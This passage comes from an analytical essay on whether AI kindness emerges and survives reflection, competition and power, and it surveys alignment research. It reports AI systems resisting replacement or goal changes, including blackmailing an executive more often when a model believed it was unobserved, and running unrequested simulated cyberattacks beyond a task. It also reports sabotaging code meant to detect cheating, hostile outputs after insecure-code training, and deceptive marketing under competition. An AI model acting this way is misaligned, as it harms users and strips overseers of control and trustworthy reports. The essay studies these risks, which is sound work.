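The points were also worth nothing to the models, so a reasoning model may have treated the question as an exercise in game theory and given the textbook answer. The differences between developers support this sort of explanation. Claude's behavior hardly changed when it reasoned, and DeepSeek-V3 mostly kept its points even without reasoning. How a company trains its model seems to matter at least as much as whether the model reasons.

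Li and Shirado suggest, but haven't tested, that human feedback taught the models to give, while reasoning methods carried over a competitive approach from programs designed to win at poker. Keeping the points was a poor strategy when the game continued. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. The more intelligent students in Proto's experiment had learned to cooperate in repeated games, but cooperation among the o1 players stayed at around 20 percent.

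Another experiment found that stronger models cooperated better. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of language models share resources such as the fish in a lake. All but the most capable models used up the resources, and even the best model preserved them in fewer than 54 percent of runs. The models did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. As with humans, ability seems to help most when a group has to work out that restraint benefits its members.

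These models are old, and newer ones might behave differently. The mixed results are a reason to doubt that reasoning always affects generosity in the same way.

### What do models value as they improve?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving lives. They used thousands of these choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. More capable models made more consistent choices. If such a model preferred A to B and B to C, for example, it was more likely to prefer A to C as well.

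The values were consistent but not fair. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Probably no developer asked for either preference. The models also became more alike as they improved, but this may not be evidence of convergence. Their developers had trained them on much of the same text, and the better models may have resembled each other more because they learned that text more accurately.

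These numbers may not reflect real preferences. The researchers made the models choose, and a model with no preference between two nationalities might still lean towards one for trivial reasons. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that small changes to how a question is presented can greatly alter the values a model seems to have. The general trend towards consistency is easier to believe than the value assigned to any particular life. If the trend continues, future models will have more definite values, but those values won't necessarily be kinder.

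### Six thousand pieces of unsafe code

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that changing one of a model's habits can change others, which suggests that a model's kindness is not a collection of separate habits. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered requests for computer code with code that hackers could exploit, and didn't warn the user. The examples contained nothing about humans or AI.

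The researchers then asked the model general questions. On a selected set, it gave hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. It said AIs should enslave humans and gave a bored user dangerous advice. A version trained on safe code stayed friendly, and so did one trained on the same unsafe code in conversations where the user requested it for a security class, so the code alone didn't cause the change. The model seems to have learned that it was an assistant that secretly harms people, and then behaved that way outside coding too.

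Later experiments fit this explanation. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside such models that they linked to villainous characters in the training text. They restored good behaviour by training the models on a few hundred harmless examples. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. In 12 percent of trials, it then sabotaged code meant to help detect such cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks, most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

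These results suggest that a model's considerate behaviours are linked as parts of one character, which is encouraging for people who hope to train models to be kind. But the training data also describes many unkind characters, and a little training on an unrelated task can make the model behave like one of them. A month of writing bad software would be very unlikely to make a person recommend slavery, so whatever dispositions models have inherited from us seem less stable than ours.

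### Have the most capable models behaved better?

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report on the company's tests of the model, describes it as the best-aligned model the company had released. The card also says the model probably posed a greater alignment risk than any before it, because a more capable system can do more damage when it misbehaves.

Tests of OpenAI's models were less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. Some of the difference may be skill, since a weaker model could attempt the same attack and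 fail. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

More capable models haven't clearly become better behaved, and tests of their behaviour mostly don't measure kindness. A model might exceed its instructions because it is careless or too eager to finish a task, and it might obey them without caring about anyone. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret when a model can detect that it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4 a chance to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it. It did so in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was being tested.

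Frank's honest employee earns trust because she can't easily fake a blush. A language model has no involuntary sign that people know how to read, and it learned from many descriptions of how caring people talk. Its words are therefore weaker evidence of its motives than the same words from a person. Researchers who study a model's internal activity may eventually find a better sign.

### Building social drives deliberately

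Byrnes would rather not rely on imitation or luck to make AIs kind. He thinks innate drives lead most people to develop social feelings as they grow up, and he spends most of his working time trying to figure out how those drives operate. He hopes this will help produce a science that can predict, from a mind's innate drives and the environment it grows up in, what it will end up wanting. Engineers could then design drives to suit an AI. He thinks copying the human drives exactly would be a very bad plan, and he also opposes putting AIs in a simulated tribe and waiting for evolution to make them nice.

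Advocates of shard theory think that children develop a love of other people within their lifetimes, along with many other drives, from fairly simple rewards and the right experiences, rather than inheriting it fully formed. If so, developers could try to choose an AI's rewards and early experiences so that it develops concern for others, without knowing why evolution gave humans the rewards it did. Wentworth is more cautious. He thinks niceness and cooperation may be natural enough concepts for many minds to discover, but suspects that the human versions are specific to a world made up mainly of human minds.

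The simulations of hungry animals are a very small example of what these researchers want to build. One extra term in an equation turned an animal that ignored its partner into one that fed it. But motives that work in one setting can fail in another. When Mohamed and colleagues let each agent see only the part of the map around it, the agents that disliked inequality stopped cooperating because they reacted to inequalities that didn't exist, while the agents that wanted others to do well kept cooperating.

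Connecting an AI to what people need will also be harder. In the simplest simulations, the agent can read its partner's hunger directly. Yoshida and Man tried a more realistic version, in which the agent first learned how its own energy level affected its expression, then had to infer its partner's hunger from the partner's outward expression. It could learn to help this way, but expressions in the simulation always reflect an agent's true state, whereas people can smile when they are miserable. An AI with a drive to relieve the distress it sees in human faces might find it easier to change people's expressions than to relieve their distress.

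## Does kindness survive reflection and power?

A mind that starts out kind may not stay kind. People change their values as they think about them, and an AI that could edit itself might change its values faster and more thoroughly. It might also have to compete with less kind AIs, or become so powerful that nobody could punish it for cruelty.

### Sorting out conflicting goals

When an agent reflects, it examines its goals, resolves conflicts among them, and may change them. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares expects a trained AI to have many such conflicts, because training gives it a messy set of drives that happened to correlate with reward. He imagines an AI that is kind when it thinks about particular people but recommends ruthless moves when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. On reflection, it might decide that the game theory is right and replace its kindness with other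 tools that serve the same purpose.

People don't always end up following their stronger drive. Soares describes someone who loves sneering at the other side but has a slight doubt about it, and eventually stops because of that doubt. Most of us would welcome this change, but a slight doubt about kindness could grow in the same way and lead someone to stop being kind.

He also imagines an AI that is kind only to people in front of its camera. It might notice that a woman matters to it only while she is in the room, though nothing about her changes when she leaves. It could remove this inconsistency by caring about everyone, including the billions of people it will never see, or by caring about nobody. Both rules are consistent, so wanting to be consistent gives the AI no reason to prefer either one.

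The outcome might instead depend on something trivial, such as whether the woman is in the room when the AI reflects. If she is there and the AI asks itself which rule it prefers at that moment, its kindness to her gives it a reason to reject the rule that would make her worthless. If it reflects at night, when the room is empty, it has no such objection to giving up kindness altogether.

Soares admits that each of his examples is implausible, but he uses them to argue that small differences in how an AI reflects could lead to very different results. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the supplement to their book, he and Yudkowsky say they know several people who trace their personal philosophy to a single thought they had one day when they were about six, and who doubt that they were bound to have it.

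If reflection could lead a slightly kind AI to almost any values, we should be less confident either that its kindness will last or that it will disappear. Soares's pessimistic conclusion also depends on the claim that few of the possible results are good for people, which Christiano disputes.

### The child in the pond

Soares compares the AI's camera to the way people's desire to save a drowning child depends on the situation. In 1972, Singer argued that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. He thought distance made no moral difference, so people in rich countries should make similar sacrifices for children they will never meet.

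A reader who accepts Singer's argument that distance doesn't matter morally could extend their concern to distant children or stop caring about the child drowning in a nearby pond. Some people have given away much of their income because of the argument, and hardly anyone has decided to let the nearby child drown. Most readers still treat the two children differently. They couldn't bear to walk past the pond, and other people would condemn them if they did. An AI might have neither of these reasons to keep caring about the child it can see.

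One experiment suggested that people, too, sometimes resolve such inconsistencies by caring less. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic asked people who had just earned $5 to give some of it to charity. Those who read about a seven-year-old girl called Rokia gave an average of $2.83, while those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.17. When the researchers first explained that people tend to give more to help a specific person than to help people described by statistics, gifts from those who read about Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts from those who read the statistics hardly changed. But when Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with about 1,000 people, those who read about Rokia gave no more than those who read the statistics, even without the explanation. We therefore shouldn't rely much on the original result.

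### Would kindness turn out to be a confused idea?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave another reason for doubt in the 2023 discussion with Christiano. He thought an AI about as capable as a human might conceivably have pseudokindness. But he didn't expect it to last, because he thought "existing", "weak", "agent" and "preference" were probably confused concepts that a wiser mind would replace.

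Habryka compared Christiano to someone in a pre-modern society who is surprised that future people will do nothing for the gods in the sky. People stopped caring about sky gods because the idea of a god no longer seemed to describe anything real, and they didn't feel they had become harsh or abandoned their values. Habryka still likes the ancient gods, but he cares about them very differently from how he cares about people.

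Habryka expects something similar to happen to his own kindness. He says he doesn't really know what it means for a rat to want something. He suspects that after enough thought he would see no reason to favour creatures that happened to be alive in 2022 over better ones that could exist instead. He thinks other minds would reach different conclusions, many of which he would dislike.

Christiano replied that this was really a claim about what humans would do if they thought for a long time, and he didn't believe it. He doubted that humanity would give up 99 percent of its kindness to existing creatures. In his view, utilitarians often treat possible beings and existing ones alike, but few other people do.

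Greenblatt also found Habryka's prediction implausible. He said he might shut down copies of himself to free resources for something better, because he would accept being shut down if he were one of the copies. But he would probably keep alive anyone who didn't want to die, and he thought most humans and aliens would do the same. He added that people may make binding commitments before they finish reflecting, so their present values could still count later. Habryka answered that these objections still relied on the ordinary idea of a preference, which he expected to break down.

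We think the comparison with gods is weaker than it looks. People stopped making sacrifices to sky gods because they concluded that the gods didn't exist, but an injured hedgehog does exist, and it would still be injured if we had a better theory of its brain. People can also keep caring about something after their concepts change. Those who cared about whales had no reason to stop when they learned that whales aren't fish. Habryka's argument is more convincing about unclear cases, such as what a baby wants, and an AI might find everything humans want similarly unclear.

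Some forms of kindness also depend less on these concepts. Carlsmith imagines law-abiding neighbours who fill their garages with boxes of paperclips. Others may find the hobby pointless, but in a liberal society they leave the neighbours alone, because what someone does with their own property is their own business. An agent that gives others this freedom doesn't have to work out what they would ideally want. It still needs some idea of who counts as a neighbour and what belongs to them, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that many kinds of mind would arrive at this ethic.

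### Why an agent would protect its goals

Another participant replied to Habryka that agents won't go through a process of reflection if they can predict the result would horrify them. An AI that already cared about people would therefore try to stay recognisably kind as it changed.

The general reasoning comes from a 2008 talk by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He imagines an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who tries to give it the goal of burning them. If the arsonist succeeded, the agent's future self would destroy what it now values, so the agent has a reason to resist. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, Omohundro argues that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will have such tendencies unless something explicitly counteracts them.

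The same reasoning can protect kindness. Suppose an AI tries to maximise

paperclips + 0.1 × human welfare.

Suppose an AI values each paperclip at 1 point and each unit of human welfare at 0.1 points. It has enough metal for 1,000 paperclips, but by making one fewer it could raise human welfare from 0 to 100 units. If it keeps its goals, it will help, and the result will be worth 999 + 0.1 × 100 = 1,009 points. If it deletes its concern for humans, it will make all 1,000 paperclips and leave human welfare at 0. Judged by its current goals, that outcome is worth only 1,000 points, so it keeps its concern. Even if it valued each unit of welfare at only 0.02 points, helping would still win by 1,001 to 1,000, so an AI that cares only slightly about humans can have reason to keep that concern when helping them means giving up little else.

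Omohundro allows three exceptions to his claim that an AI will protect its goals from change. An agent might have goals that refer to its own stored goals, or it might need the memory they take up. It might also give itself a desire for revenge and let an enemy know, to deter an attack. Similar strategic reasoning could lead an AI to give up kindness. If an AI cares about people, any rival that can threaten them can blackmail it, so it might protect them better by ceasing to care and proving that it no longer does.

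### Kindness the agent doesn't endorse

The paperclip calculation protects kindness only if kindness is among the values the AI uses to judge changes to itself. A smoker craves cigarettes but might gladly take a pill that removed the craving. Suppose an AI's kindness is a similar impulse to help people, and the AI judges its plans only by how many paperclips they will produce. If it expects to make 999 paperclips with the impulse and 1,000 without it, it will remove the impulse.

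Yudkowsky and Soares think any humanlike drives in an AI would probably be of this kind. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, they argue that an AI might not like having an impulse such as curiosity and might replace it with calculation. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they say an AI will fix only what it regards as flaws, and warn that any progress developers made in giving it humane goals "might be undone in an afternoon."

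Omohundro's talk also describes how an AI could lose kindness before its goals were settled. He expects agents to remove conflicts among their preferences, because conflicts waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. An AI with conflicting preferences would therefore have to decide what its goals were before it could protect them, and it might decide against kindness.

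An early AI could also change its goals by mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare some such changes to drug addiction, in which a person takes one bad step and may never want to turn back. An agent that wants to preserve its goals has a reason to avoid such a step only if it can foresee the result.

Christiano's picture of a mind as a committee is more encouraging. Its kind members would vote against their own removal, and the others would gain very little by overruling them if kindness used only a trillionth of the mind's resources. This assumes that the kind members can vote on changes to the mind as well as on how it uses its resources.

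Most people endorse their own kindness, and few would take a pill that made them stop caring about their friends. Nobody knows whether an AI would also endorse the kindness it got from training.

### Do language models defend their values?

Researchers can test how today's language models respond to proposed changes, even though the models can't freely redesign themselves. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues estimated how models valued futures in which their own preferences had changed. Larger models were more opposed to substantial changes. This finding depends on the same forced choices as the paper's other results, and the researchers say it doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

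In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained some models on principles, based on Aristotle's ethics, for a virtuous agent that pursues excellence and has a sense of its own dignity and independence. They trained others on principles for a subordinate agent that accepts the goals humans set for it. They then tested the models in 240 invented workplace scenarios. In each, a model read staff emails about a decision that affected it, such as a plan to change its goals, replace it with a better model or make it get approval before acting.

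The virtuous models acted against these decisions significantly more often than the subordinate models did. But the subordinate models were more likely to help users do harm, which is a serious disadvantage if the wrong person is in charge.

This is only indirect evidence that models protect their values. The score counted both polite requests to reconsider and blackmail, and it combined changes to a model's goals with changes to its job. The virtuous models had also learned principles that favour independence, so they may have resisted because of those principles rather than to protect other values. The principles for the subordinate agent included care for humanity, which suggests developers can train a model to express concern for people without making it resist correction.

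*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes 54 runs of an experiment in which models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs for every model. No model developed a value oriented towards deception, manipulation, power-seeking or harm.

These models kept curiosity, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect a reflective AI might discard. But they were editing a page of text, not their weights, and developers had probably already trained them to sound curious and honest. Kindness wasn't among the three values that all the models shared.

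### Competition among AIs

An AI that endorses its kindness could still lose to rivals that have none. Eli Tyre, another participant in these debates, expects AIs to build new AIs that vary in how much they care about humans and how well they seize resources. Those best at seizing resources, and at building successors that do the same, will become more common, so after many generations AIs will have whatever values helped most in the early competition. Tyre thinks competition is especially likely to remove very small amounts of care. Slight kindness would save us only if early AIs had some and AIs learned to coordinate before many generations had passed.

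Greenblatt replied that a kind AI can be patient. If it wants to help people in the long run, it can see that it needs power first, compete as hard as a ruthless rival, and be kind once it is secure. Selection acts on behaviour, so it wouldn't favour the ruthless AI over the patient one.

Tyre agrees that this would work for AIs that plan far ahead. But he expects the first AIs to be short-sighted and inconsistent, much as humans are, and competition among them would favour those with more useful values. The sooner far-sighted AIs appear, the more kindness he expects to survive.

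Whether kindness survives also depends on how much it reduces an AI's number of successors. Suppose half of all AIs are slightly kind, and that this reduces their number of successors by a millionth in each generation. After 1,000 generations, they will still make up 49.98 percent of the population. If the reduction is instead 1 percent per generation, only about one AI in 23,000 will be kind.

Greenblatt accepts that keeping people alive could come to require far more resources. If competing AIs built so much industry that the oceans boiled, people would need enormous shelters to survive, and an AI willing to use only a millionth of its resources couldn't provide them. He is fairly optimistic that AIs would reach an agreement before then. An AI that plans to be kind later also has to keep people alive in the meantime, or at least store copies of their minds, and its concern for them has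 to survive every change it makes to itself.

Some evidence suggests that competition changes how models behave. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to succeed in simulated markets, elections and social media. A 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 percent and disinformation nearly tripled. This happened even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

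El and Zou tested honesty rather than kindness, and we can't tell how much of each gain came from deception. But if much of it did, honesty put these models at a disadvantage of a few percent, not a millionth, and competition would quickly remove a trait with a disadvantage that large.

### Does power make people care less?

People often say that power corrupts. If power makes even humans less kind, that is a reason to worry that an AI that is kind while its developers can switch it off may become less kind once they can't.

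The most famous evidence that power makes people cruel is poor. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford, and stopped the experiment after six days because some guards had become cruel. In 2019 Thibault Le Texier showed from the archives that the experimenters had coached the guards. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran another mock prison for the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

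Smaller experiments have had mixed results. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked people to write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them, and then to draw an E on their own foreheads. Of those who wrote about having power, 33 percent drew the E so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 percent of the others. The researchers concluded that power makes people less likely to consider how others see things. In 2016 Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated a related experiment from the same paper at 20 universities and online, and found almost no effect.

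Gerben van Kleef and colleagues (2008) had pairs of strangers tell each other about painful experiences. People who generally felt more powerful reported less compassion for their partners. But the researchers hadn't given anyone power, so callousness may have helped some people gain it, or something else may have caused both.

Studies of wealth, which often brings power, have also produced conflicting results. Paul Piff and colleagues (2010) found that people of lower social class were more generous. Martin Korndörfer and colleagues (2015) used much larger and more representative surveys, and mostly found that people of higher class were more likely to give and volunteer.

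Experiments that give people real power over money may be more informative. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) made some participants leaders, who decided how to divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more options were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. This suggests that power can make people behave more selfishly, but that may be because they have more opportunity, not because they care less.

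Power may also allow people to act on values they already have. Serena Chen and colleagues (2001) seated students in either a professor's chair or a visitor's chair and let them divide tasks between themselves and another student. In the professor's chair, those who usually paid attention to other people's needs took on more of the work, while those who thought of relationships as exchanges left more of it to the other student. This result is also uncertain, since researchers have often failed to reproduce the results of studies that use such subtle cues.

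If power mostly reveals what an agent already wants, an AI that cares about people has no special reason to stop caring when it becomes powerful, but one that behaves well only under supervision does have a reason to stop behaving well. Developers can't safely test which kind they have built by giving an AI enough power to ignore them.
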